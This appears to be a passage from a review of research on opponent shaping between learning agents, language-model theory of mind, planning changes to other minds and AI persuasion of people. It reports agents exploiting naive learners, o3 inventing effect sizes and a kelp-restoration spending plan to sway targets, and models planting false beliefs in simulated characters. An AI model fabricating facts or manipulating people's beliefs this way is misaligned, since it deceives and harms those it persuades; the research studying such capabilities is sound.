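A high score against a learner does not prove that an agent is shaping it, since a good fixed strategy might score as well. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. Their agent uses a learned rule to revise its policy after each match, based only on its own experience and payoffs. By the end of 50 matches, a naive learner was cooperating in 92.9 per cent of rounds and the shaper in 16.4 per cent. They then replayed the runs with the shaper using its final policy from the first match onwards, and the naive learner cooperated in 14.1 per cent of rounds. So the cooperation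 came from the way the shaper's policy changed over time. The shaper almost always cooperated with a copy of itself. In the coin game, however, it learned much as an ordinary learner does and showed no sign of shaping.

### ShapeLLM

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested whether one language model could shape another. Both agents were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small model with about two billion parameters. They played two-player games in which each player had two possible actions, and they chose an action each turn by generating one token, such as "C" or "D".

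The researchers arranged play into trials, following earlier work, including *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023). Each trial had five episodes of 20 rounds. The opponent was a naive learner that saw only the rules and the result of the last round, and reinforcement learning updated its parameters after every episode. The shaper also saw a running count of every outcome since the trial began, such as how often both players had cooperated. Its parameters changed only at the end of the trial, to increase its total reward over all five episodes. It could therefore learn that play in one episode affected how the opponent behaved in the next. The researchers called this method ShapeLLM.

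After training, each pair played 100 games. The table gives average payoffs per round.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, cooperative variant | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

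In this prisoner's dilemma, each player scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 4 and the other player scores 0. The shaper's score of 3.96 means it defected almost all the time while its opponent kept cooperating. The opponent could have scored at least 1 by defecting. It may not have learned this because a learner that has almost stopped defecting rarely sees what defecting would score.

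In matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The opponent lost more than half the time, so its choices must have become predictable, since random choices would have lost only half the time. In Chicken, when two naive learners played each other, one always ended up going straight for a payoff of 3 and the other swerving for a payoff of 1, but which player went straight varied between runs. When a shaper played, it was always the one that went straight.

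Shaping helped both agents in the Stag Hunt. Players who hunt stag together get 4 each, but a player who hunts stag alone gets nothing. A player who hunts hare gets 3 if the other hunts stag and 1 if both hunt hare. Nine in ten pairs of naive learners settled on hare, while every pair with a shaper learned to hunt stag together. In the cooperative variant of the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent again learned to cooperate, and this time it received nearly 3 per round. But the researchers had raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. Whether the method exploited or helped the opponent depended on what the shaper was rewarded for.

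Several checks support the claim that the shaper was influencing its opponent's learning. The researchers changed the tokens that stood for each action to produce opponents that initially cooperated about 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time, and the shaper exploited all of them. They also gave one of two naive learners a count of outcomes within the current episode. This made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies, but in Chicken the better-informed learner averaged 2.60 and its opponent 1.38, which looked like shaping. The researchers then changed the opponent's tokens so that it was initially more inclined to go straight. The better-informed learner now got the worse result in every run, so its earlier advantage had come from the starting conditions, whereas the real shaper still won against that opponent.

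The researchers adjusted the shaper's training settings separately for different games and opponents, which an agent facing a stranger could not do. They tested one small model and note that limiting it to single tokens rules out most ways language models could influence each other, such as signalling intentions or negotiating before a move. The opponent also had to be retrained on its games with the shaper, so a model whose parameters stay fixed while it is in use could not be shaped by this route. Garcia Segura and colleagues warn that models which keep learning from their interactions could be exploited in this way.

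### Language models that learn together

Most developers will not set out to build a shaper. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) studied language models that train alongside each other, each for its own reward. One of the three games was a prisoner's dilemma with the actions renamed A and B so that the models would not recognise it. In another, two players who valued a pile of coins differently exchanged messages and then each claimed a share. The models tended to cooperate at first, but ordinary reinforcement learning made them greedy in all three games. The greedy agents could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that cooperated too readily when set to use little reasoning.

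The researchers then adapted Advantage Alignment, a shaping method that needs little enough compute to use on language models. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turns out than the agent's average in that situation, and ordinary training reinforces actions in proportion to their advantage. Advantage Alignment adds a second term, which multiplies the other agent's advantage from the action by a total of the learning agent's own recent advantages. This builds reciprocity into the learning rule, because training reinforces actions that help the other agent when the learning agent has been doing well lately and discourages them when it has been doing badly. Piche and colleagues report higher joint payoffs, with agents that stop cooperating when the other agent is greedy. The method needs both agents' rewards during training, though not afterwards, so it suits a developer who trains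 both sides.

### Learning within a single conversation

An agent with fixed parameters can still adapt *in context*, by changing its behaviour in response to earlier events in the same game or conversation, and another agent can influence how it adapts. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy chosen at random, and had to infer from its opponent's moves which kind it was facing. The learning agents came to cooperate with each other.

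The researchers trained agents in separate stages to find out why. An agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to identify its opponent and adopt the best response within a single game. A new agent trained against a frozen copy of this one learned extortion, because an opponent that adapts can be led into cooperating on terms that are bad for it. When the researchers then trained two extorters against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation until both cooperated most of the time.

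Cooperation therefore depended on the agents being open to exploitation. When the researchers told each agent whom it was playing, it no longer needed to infer anything from its opponent's moves, and the agents ended up defecting against each other. They also ended up defecting when they trained only against each other, without the fixed strategies. Weis and colleagues expect the mechanism to carry over to large language models, which already learn in context and train on varied material, but they tested it only on small networks in this one game.

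Results with language models suggest that larger models are not necessarily better at dealing with a shaper. In *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), models played a seeker-and-hider game in which the most sophisticated opponent modelled how another agent learns. Against that opponent, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters scored −4.9 as seeker and −11.1 as hider. The version with 72 billion parameters did worse, at −13.0 and −16.1, though Qwen2.5 is well behind current models. Requesting more reasoning effort did not consistently improve results, but that comparison mixes older and newer test runs.

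## What language models can infer about other minds

An agent that shapes an opponent can learn from many rounds of play against it, but a language model writing to a stranger usually has to infer what the person knows and will do just from some text about them. Most research on this ability tests only prediction, by having the model read a story and answer questions about the characters.

### False-belief stories and small changes to them

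In 2023, Michal Kosinski gave language models stories based on the false-belief task. In one, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and Sam, who can't see inside, reads the label. In another, John puts a cat in a basket, and Mark moves it to a box while John is out. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave a 99 per cent probability that Sam believed the bag held chocolate, and a 98 per cent probability that John would look for the cat in the basket. Kosinski concluded that the best models performed about as well as nine-year-olds. He suggested that theory of mind may have emerged as a by-product of their training, according to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025).

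Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed these stories so that the character no longer had a reason to hold the false belief. One of his altered items, lightly reworded, is:

> A bag is full of popcorn, with no chocolate in it. The bag is clear plastic, so anyone can see the contents, but its label says "chocolate" and not "popcorn". Sam has never seen this bag before. She finds it and reads the label. She believes that the bag is full of …

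GPT-3.5 completed the last sentence with "chocolate", as it had for the original story. It made the same kind of mistake on other versions.

| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's wrong answer | Probability it gave that answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend Sam believes has told her it holds popcorn | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
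| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | John thinks the cat is in the basket | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks the cat is in the basket | 99% |

When Ullman asked GPT-3.5 which food Sam would be delighted to find in the transparent bag, it favoured popcorn, the right answer. An accidental extra space before one sentence was enough to make it favour chocolate.

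Larger models soon did better on the standard tests. In 2024, Strachan and others compared GPT-4 with people on existing tasks. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, report that GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and outperformed them on irony and other non-literal language.

In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container story in small steps to find the cause of the errors. Models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. Many of the errors disappeared when the story stated this explicitly, which suggests that the models lacked a fact about seeing rather than the ability to represent a belief.

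### Whether reasoning step by step helps

Since then, developers have used reinforcement learning to train *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested several of them on stories altered in the same ways as Ullman's. They wrote new stories because Ullman's are public and may be in the models' training data. A model received full marks only if both its answer and its explanation were right. The averages below come from the paper's scores for each question.

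| Model | All 14 questions | Without the four on visible objects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Claude, without reasoning | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The four questions in the last column come from two stories that nearly every model got wrong. In one, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase, and Adu comes back into the room. Claude reasoned that this was a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues count this as wrong because Adu would see the flower on the suitcase. They suggest the correct answer is obvious only to someone who can picture the room.

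But in Ullman's version of this story, the returning character looks around, and the new version leaves that out. A person could reasonably answer "on the chest" for the moment before Adu looks, so these zeros are weak evidence of a failure. On the remaining questions, Claude did clearly better with reasoning than without it. Without reasoning, it answered that a man who had put toys in a shoebox and written "nike shoes" on it himself would believe it held shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach. But the test is small, and Claude with reasoning turned off is not the same as the model before reasoning training.

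*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares nine models on three benchmarks and finds that reasoning gives no consistent advantage. HiToM asks about beliefs nested up to four deep in stories with deceptive characters, ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers a wide range of mental states. The table gives accuracy for eight of the models, with the non-reasoning version first in each pair.

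| Models | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o3 | 0.607 / 0.747 | 0.822 / 0.817 | 0.797 / 0.818 |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 0.694 / 0.549 | 0.782 / 0.749 | 0.763 / 0.801 |
| Qwen3-8B without / with reasoning | 0.558 / 0.481 | 0.705 / 0.648 | 0.674 / 0.729 |
| Qwen3-32B without / with reasoning | 0.586 / 0.680 | 0.732 / 0.714 | 0.754 / 0.775 |

More reasoning sometimes lowered models' scores. On HiToM, o3 scored 0.838 at its lowest effort setting and 0.693 at its highest. Cutting off Qwen3-8B's reasoning early and making it answer raised its score from 0.481 to 0.706. Removing the multiple-choice options raised R1's score from 0.549 to 0.691. When the options were shown, the reasoning models tended to look for ways to justify them instead of following the story.

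The limit on output length may be a simpler explanation for part of this. Gong and colleagues limited output to 2,048 tokens wherever they could, which is roughly 8,000 characters of English. R1's errors on HiToM peak at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, so some of them may be answers that reached the limit before they were finished. The limit could also make high effort look harmful and an early cut-off look helpful. The lower scores on ToMATO are harder to explain this way, since R1's errors there depended less on length.

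Reasoning can also change which mistakes a model makes. De Haan and colleagues reproduce earlier results on ParaphrasedToMi, a set of reworded false-belief stories that includes controls in which the character's belief is true. GPT-4o answered 38.5 per cent of the false-belief questions correctly and 80.5 per cent of the true-belief ones. The reasoning model o1-preview got every false-belief question right but only 36 per cent of the true-belief ones. Raising the effort setting of another model, o3-mini, increased its accuracy on false beliefs from 62.5 to 99.5 per cent but reduced its accuracy on true ones from 65.5 to 28.5 per cent. A model that always answered as if the character were mistaken would show the same pattern, and would get full marks on a test with only false-belief stories.

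### Stating a belief and using it

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, test separately whether a model can say what a person knows and whether it can predict what that person will do. In one of their 1,147 stories, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model then answers three questions, each with two possible answers:

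- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
- If she paid, was that reasonable?

The benchmark calls the first question *explicit* theory of mind and the other two *applied*. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", so the model has to infer that nobody can see into a closed can.

Recent models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 were all more than 95 per cent accurate on the first question, but their accuracy fell by at least 30 percentage points when they had to predict behaviour. Of the 21 models, only o1-preview scored above 80 per cent on predicting behaviour, at 84.1 per cent. Most models were even less accurate when judging whether the behaviour was reasonable.

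Guessing would score 50 per cent, and several models did much worse. GPT-4o-mini scored 93.0 per cent on awareness, 40.6 per cent on behaviour and 22.3 per cent on judgement. A model that scores well below chance is making a systematic mistake, which in this case is to answer as though Mary had read the first sentence of the story. A model with this weakness could correctly say that a reviewer has not noticed a flaw in a plan and still predict that the reviewer will reject the plan because of it.

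These models might be unable to predict a character's action from the character's beliefs, or they might be able to but often fail. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested which was true by giving three small models different kinds of help. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 51.5 per cent overall, but it recognised what the characters knew 99.4 per cent of the time and predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9 per cent of the time.

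Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its accuracy on behaviour to 63.2 per cent. The researchers then briefly trained a small set of extra parameters before each question, using an answered question about a similar story, and reset them afterwards. Together with the reminder, this training brought the score to 69.7 per cent. Placing the answered question in the prompt without training raised the score to 66.0 per cent, but accuracy on judgement fell from 26.2 to 14.0 per cent.

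The model can therefore often make the right prediction once something directs it to the belief. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove the model already had the relevant knowledge, because the answered examples also supply information. An example from a similar story may mainly teach the model to choose the answer that fits an unaware character. The gap varies between tests. On OpenToM, which uses longer stories, it was never more than 8.5 points, and on DynToM, where mental states change over time, one model did better on the applied questions. But DynToM was hard for all three models, and none scored above 40 per cent overall, whatever help it was given.

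### Predicting an opponent

Another way to test whether a model uses its predictions is to have it play a game. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 251 people with 2,099 runs of language models in two games. In the paper, mentalization means inferring other people's beliefs and intentions to guide one's own choices.

In the inspection game, an employee works or shirks and an employer decides whether to inspect. The employee does best by working when the employer inspects and shirking when it does not. Each person or model played 150 rounds as the employee, against a program that took into account what the employee would expect it to do. People averaged 0.545 points a round, not significantly different from GPT-5's 0.533. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.371 because it shirked in about 95 per cent of rounds. It averaged 0.556 when the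 researchers told it to predict the employer's choice before making its own.

The same instruction helped Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose predictions were significantly worse than chance, and a DeepSeek model whose predictions were no better than chance. Better prediction therefore cannot explain all of the improvement. Groups that changed their choice more often tended to earn more, so simply breaking out of a fixed pattern may have helped.

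The researchers also fitted formal models of decision-making to the choices. The model that best fitted both people and GPT-5 assumes that the player considers how its own choice will affect what the opponent expects next. It predicted GPT-5's average payoff well but underestimated how often GPT-5 switched between working and shirking (43% of rounds, against an actual 53%). The good fit shows that GPT-5's choices look like those of a player who reasons this way, but a different process inside GPT-5 could produce similar choices.

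In the other game, people and language models played rock-paper-scissors against programs of three levels of sophistication. For the language models, meaningless letters replaced the three moves. GPT-5 scored higher than people at every level, and it did better as its opponent became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse. The researchers estimated that GPT-5 usually reasoned one level deeper than its opponent, and that people did so reliably only against the simplest program.

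This is good evidence that a language model can adapt to an opponent, but the comparison with people is not quite even. The models received the history of choices as text, while people had to remember the earlier rounds and make each choice within three seconds. The 2,099 runs also came from only a few models, so they are much weaker evidence about language models in general than the results from 251 people are about people in general.

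### Beliefs inside the model

A model's answers don't show whether anything inside it corresponds to a character's belief. Researchers can look for this in its *activations*, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) did so with Mistral-7B, a small open model, in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*. In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one version of the story. The researchers followed each story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", and labelled it true or false both for the character (here, Noor) and for an observer who knows everything.

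They then trained *probes*, simple classifiers, to predict these labels from the activations. Each probe used one of the network's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true for the observer. Most could not predict whether it was true for Noor, but a small group in the middle layers did so with over 80 per cent accuracy. Some of these heads carried enough information to identify both labels at once.

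A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Zhu and colleagues also changed the activations while the model was answering. They shifted the activations of the chosen heads in the direction that the probes associated with a statement being true for the character but false for the observer. The table gives the share of questions about the character's beliefs that the models answered correctly.

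| Model | Belief is true | Belief is false | Both versions of a story right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Mistral-7B, after the change | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-7B, after the change | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.38 |

Pushing the same number of heads in random directions made almost no difference, so the direction itself affects the answers. When the character's belief was false, the direction found from questions about beliefs also raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on questions about what the character would do, from 0.30 to 0.40.

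The last column shows the share of stories for which each model got both versions right. Mistral-7B's share nearly doubled, so it had become better at distinguishing a character who saw the swap from one who missed it. DeepSeek-7B improved on false beliefs but got worse on true ones, and its share stayed almost the same. The change mostly made DeepSeek-7B more likely to give the answer that contradicts the facts of the story.

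Zhu and colleagues treat the all-knowing observer's belief as the model's own, because the model has read the whole story. The probe shows only that the activations carry information about what is true in the story. The experiment does not test whether this amounts to a belief of the model's own. Both models are also far smaller than the ones that do well on current tests.

### From test scores to theory of mind

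An argument that language models have a theory of mind because they pass these tests needs four premises:

1. The models answer questions about characters' beliefs correctly.
2. They work out the answers and do not simply recall them from training.
3. Working out the answers requires attributing beliefs to the characters.
4. Anyone who can do this for characters in a story has theory of mind.

For most short stories, recent models correctly answer questions about a character's belief, though this is less certain when the belief is true.

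The main objection to the claim that language models work the answers out is *contamination*, meaning that the classic tests, and much discussion of them, were probably in the training data. Critics raised this against the comparison by Strachan and others. For a later version of his study, Kosinski had an assistant who did not know the hypothesis write forty new false-belief tasks, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Another group built a new test set and found GPT-4 about ten percentage points below people. These results rule out recall of exact wording as the whole explanation, but familiarity with the plot may still have helped. Claude's reasoning about the flower shows how recognising a well-known kind of story can lead to the standard answer even when the details need more careful thought.

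Critics of the third premise argue that a model could use a shortcut, such as the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. Ullman compares this to a machine that answers a hundred small multiplications correctly and then fails at 213 × 261. It scores over 99 per cent, but the one failure suggests that it never learned to multiply. He therefore thinks such failures should count for more than average success.

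Pi and colleagues reply that the failures come from gaps in knowledge about the physical world. This can explain the failure with the transparent bag but not the one with Mark, since nobody needs to know anything about containers to see that the man who moved the cat knows where he put it. A better reply is that recent reasoning models get most of the altered stories right. The shortcut objection is therefore weaker than it was in 2023, but the true-belief results still support it, because a model that answers as if every character is mistaken is also using a shortcut.

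Researchers disagree partly about what "theory of mind" means. Kosinski argues that if models pass the tests we use on children, we must either accept that they have theory of mind or give up the tests. Ullman replies that we can keep the tests for people and still doubt that a model has theory of mind, because we also consider how each probably reached its answer. De Haan and colleagues treat acting as if one has a skill as the same as having it. On their view, the remaining question is how wide a range of cases the skill covers, and this is also what matters for predicting how a model will perform as a planner.

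The objection to the last premise is that a model reading a story is only a spectator. Most of the studies in the 2025 review used false-belief tests, in which the question tells the model whose belief to consider. SimpleToM's questions about behaviour don't prompt the model to consider what Mary knows, and accuracy drops sharply. Sohail and colleagues partly answer this objection, because GPT-5 had to use its predictions to choose its own moves. But their games test whether a player can predict an opponent's next choice from its earlier ones, and the opponent is never wrong about a fact that the player knows. A model could do well on both the stories and the games and still be unable to work out what to tell Harold so that he finds his lunch.

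## Whether language models can plan changes to other minds

Grace needs planning theory of mind to work out what to tell Harold. Ho and colleagues argue that she needs both a causal model of his beliefs and desires and an efficient way to search a vast number of possible actions for one that would change what he believes or wants. Moore and colleagues contrast a causal model with an *associative* one, which links cues to behaviour without representing the mental states in between.

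The difference between associative and causal models matters most when the planner doesn't know what the other person thinks. A planner with an associative model may have learned that statistics tend to persuade reviewers, and can try them on any reviewer. If the planner has a causal model instead, they can see that this reviewer's decision depends on what she believes about the tests, realise they don't know what that is, and ask her.

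### A game in which telling everything loses

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduced a game called MindGames to test whether language models can plan changes to other minds. A persuader and a target exchange messages about three policy proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or has no effect on each of three attributes, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine, but the target knows only five. The target likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each attribute, and it prefers the proposal with the highest total score on the facts it has. The persuader wins if the target chooses the proposal the persuader wants.

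In this example, adapted from one of theirs with some invented values, the proposals are about regulating language models. The target likes all three attributes, and the persuader wants proposal A.

| Proposal | Safety | Development speed | Public trust | Target's score at the start | After two disclosures | After all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 (target doesn't know) | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
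| B | 0 | +1 (target doesn't know) | +1 (target doesn't know) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | −1 (target doesn't know) | +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The target initially prefers C. If the persuader reveals that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety, the target switches to A and the persuader wins. Revealing only one of these facts would leave A and C tied, and the target in the first experiment would stay with C because it breaks ties in favour of its initial preference. If the persuader reveals all four missing facts, the target chooses B and the persuader loses.

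The researchers built every game so that a persuader cannot win just by praising its own proposal or by telling the target everything. In the *revealed* condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and values, and could win with a single message. In the *hidden* condition, it has to find this out during the conversation.

Chance is much lower than one in three, because the target starts with one wrong proposal and would move to another if it learned everything. The researchers calculated how often a persuader would win by revealing facts at random. Two of the nine facts have to come out, two must not, and five make no difference. After *n* random draws, with repeats allowed, the probability of winning is

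(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracket is the chance of drawing both useful ones, given that the harmful ones were avoided. The result peaks at 7.5 per cent, with six draws. A persuader could beat this figure with a simple rule that involves no model of the target, so a score above chance does not prove planning theory of mind.

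### Against a program that responds only to facts

In the first of three experiments by Moore and colleagues, the target was a program that truthfully answered questions about its knowledge and preferences but volunteered nothing. It accepted every disclosure as true and ignored rhetoric. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 played about 200 games in each condition, and the researchers compared it with 124 people who had played 202 hidden and 199 revealed games for the earlier study.

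When the target's mind was revealed, o3 won 65 per cent of its games. When it was hidden, o3 won 6 per cent, not significantly different from the researchers' generous estimate of chance in this experiment, 10 per cent. People won 22 per cent of their games when the target's mind was revealed and 29 per cent when it was hidden, though some never won and a few won every time. Their low score in the revealed condition suggests that the game also tests memory and calculation, since a persuader may have to keep track of 17 pieces of information.

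In the hidden condition, people asked an average of 6.1 questions about what the target knew or valued and disclosed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 and disclosed 5.3. In one game, o3 opened by praising A for speeding up development and raising public trust, but the target disliked both. o3 did not ask about the target's preferences until its fourth message, after it had already disclosed several facts. It then made up sizes for the effects to make A look best, and the program ignored them.

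An earlier model, o1-preview, showed a similar pattern in the 2025 study, winning 78 per cent of revealed games and about 18 per cent of hidden ones. Moore and colleagues then changed the instructions in the hidden condition. When o1-preview could read a well-played example first, it won 60 per cent of its games. When it had to choose explicitly on each turn between asking and disclosing, it won 80 per cent. A hint that it might want to ask about the target's preferences did not improve its results. Each version had only 20 games, so the true win rate behind the 80 per cent could be anywhere from about 58 to 92 per cent.

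o1-preview could therefore often use information about the target's mind, but it seldom set out to get it. The researchers count asking the right questions as part of theory of mind, because it implies that the persuader has a model of the target. But a persuader might also fail to ask because it takes the task to be writing a sales pitch, and a change of format would then be enough to correct it. The 2026 paper acknowledges that weak multi-step planning, limited working memory or an unusually uncooperative target could explain o3's result too.

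The program also missed some disclosures, because it used another language model to recognise them. In a check of 74 messages, that model missed 8 of the 34 disclosures that a human rater had identified. This would make the game harder for any persuader who relied on disclosing a particular fact.

### Against people

The second experiment replaced the program with people, who were each assigned a set of values and earned a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fit those values. In the third, the targets acted on their own values, which the researchers had estimated with a survey. The table shows the share of games the persuader won and, for the two experiments with human targets, the number of games in brackets.

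| Target | o3, hidden | o3, revealed | People, hidden | People, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% (43) | 66% (35) | 34% (44) | 35% (62) |
| People with their own values | 43% (23) | 94% (18) | 37% (57) | 54% (48) |

o3 now did well even when the target's mind was hidden, and it did so while asking almost nothing: 0.4 questions per game in the second experiment and 0.6 in the third. Its lead over human persuaders was statistically significant only in the revealed condition.

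Moore and colleagues then worked out what the program would have chosen given the same facts. In the hidden games of the second experiment, it would have picked o3's proposal 2 per cent of the time, whereas the human targets picked it 51 per cent of the time. When the persuader was human, the figures were 2 and 34 per cent. So both the human persuaders and the human targets were doing something that the program's rules left out.

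The human targets almost never picked a proposal that was worth less to them than the program's choice, and in 19 per cent of games they picked a better one. The tie rule may explain part of the difference between their choices and the program's. In the example above, one fact about A makes it as attractive as C. The program would stay with C, but a person who can see that the persuader wants A can agree to it without losing anything. Human targets also volunteered what they wanted, so persuaders had less need to ask.

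In the third experiment, persuaders could also try to change what the targets cared about, and o3 added a lot of detail. It told one target that a proposal for ocean energy would spend 2 per cent of its revenue on restoring kelp beds and coral. o3 had been told only whether each proposal raised, lowered or did not affect each attribute, so it had invented this spending plan.

These results come from fewer than half of the games played. In the second experiment, 152 people played 413 games. The researchers excluded 47 unfinished games and 182 in which the target's first choice did not fit the assigned values, leaving 184. In the third, 79 people played 422 games, and the same two exclusions removed 52 and 224, leaving 146. The 94 per cent figure represents 17 wins out of 18.

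Targets made their first choice before they read any messages, so the persuaders cannot have caused these mismatches. But in the revealed condition of the third experiment, the researchers dropped 65 of o3's 83 finished games and 52 of the human persuaders' 100, so the two groups of remaining targets may differ. When the researchers put the mismatched games back, o3 no longer did significantly better with the target's mind revealed than with it hidden, but its lead over human persuaders became significant in both conditions.

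o3 dates from April 2025, and developers have released several generations of models since. Its 6 per cent score against the program is evidence about that model, and it may not hold for newer ones.

### Changing beliefs without talking

A planner can also change what somebody believes by arranging what they see. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested six models on this, including GPT-5 (released in August 2025). They gave each model a set of beliefs to produce in simulated characters. The model could send characters in and out of rooms, move objects, put them in containers and change their settings, but could not talk to anyone.

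One goal requires Olivia to be in the cafeteria and believe that a laptop is in the break room, while the laptop is really in reception. The planner first brings Olivia and the laptop to the break room, then sends her to the cafeteria, and then moves the laptop to reception. Other goals concern beliefs about beliefs, or combine two or three conditions that must all be true at the end. The researchers set each of the 120 goals in five places, such as a hospital and a wedding reception, which made 600 tasks.

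They also turned each task into a story with questions about the characters' beliefs, to compare the models' ability to predict a belief with their ability to produce it. The table covers the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, with percentages calculated from the paper's counts. A model passed the question version only if it answered every question correctly.

| Model | Answered the questions | Produced the beliefs |
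|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | Less than 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |

Four models did about equally well on the questions, but GPT-5 was far better at producing the beliefs. It also produced the right beliefs in 74 of the 102 tasks where it had answered the questions incorrectly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on the questions but did worse than three other models when it had to act. A developer who tested these models only with stories could not have told which was the best planner.

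People produced the required beliefs in about 55 per cent of the false-belief tasks, and only GPT-5 did better. The 40 participants used a click-and-drag version after passing two practice tasks, and each task had one human attempt. The participants' results varied less across settings than those of the more capable models, which suggests that the models' success depended more on wording or subject matter.

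All the models were better at producing true beliefs than false ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success with a false-belief goal were about a sixth of those with a true-belief goal. Slater and colleagues call this a positive signal for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. The signal is weak, because producing a false belief takes more planning. The model has to make sure that the character sees one thing and misses another, so it can fail without being reluctant to deceive. The gap was also much smaller for GPT-5, the most capable model.

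### Why the two studies can both be right

GPT-5's success at producing beliefs is compatible with o3's failure in the hidden version of MindGames, because the planner in the simulated rooms already has the information it needs. Characters believe only what they have observed and go wherever the planner sends them. They have no unknown preferences to ask about, and they cannot refuse or become suspicious. The task is closer to the revealed version of MindGames, in which o3 also did better than people.

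One explanation is that recent models are good at predicting how a known mind will respond but worse at finding out what an unknown mind contains. Another is that GPT-5 plans better than o3. Running GPT-5 on the hidden version of MindGames would help to separate the two. The goals also differ, since the target in MindGames has to make a choice that depends on both beliefs and values, whereas a character in the simulated rooms only has to end up with a belief.

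### Persuading experts' audiences by volume

Newer models have also competed against skilled human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which persuaders had 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The AI systems included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows how far each group moved people's ratings, in percentage points, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further the AI systems moved them.

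| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, were paid for the time they spent researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations, but this did not make them significantly more persuasive.

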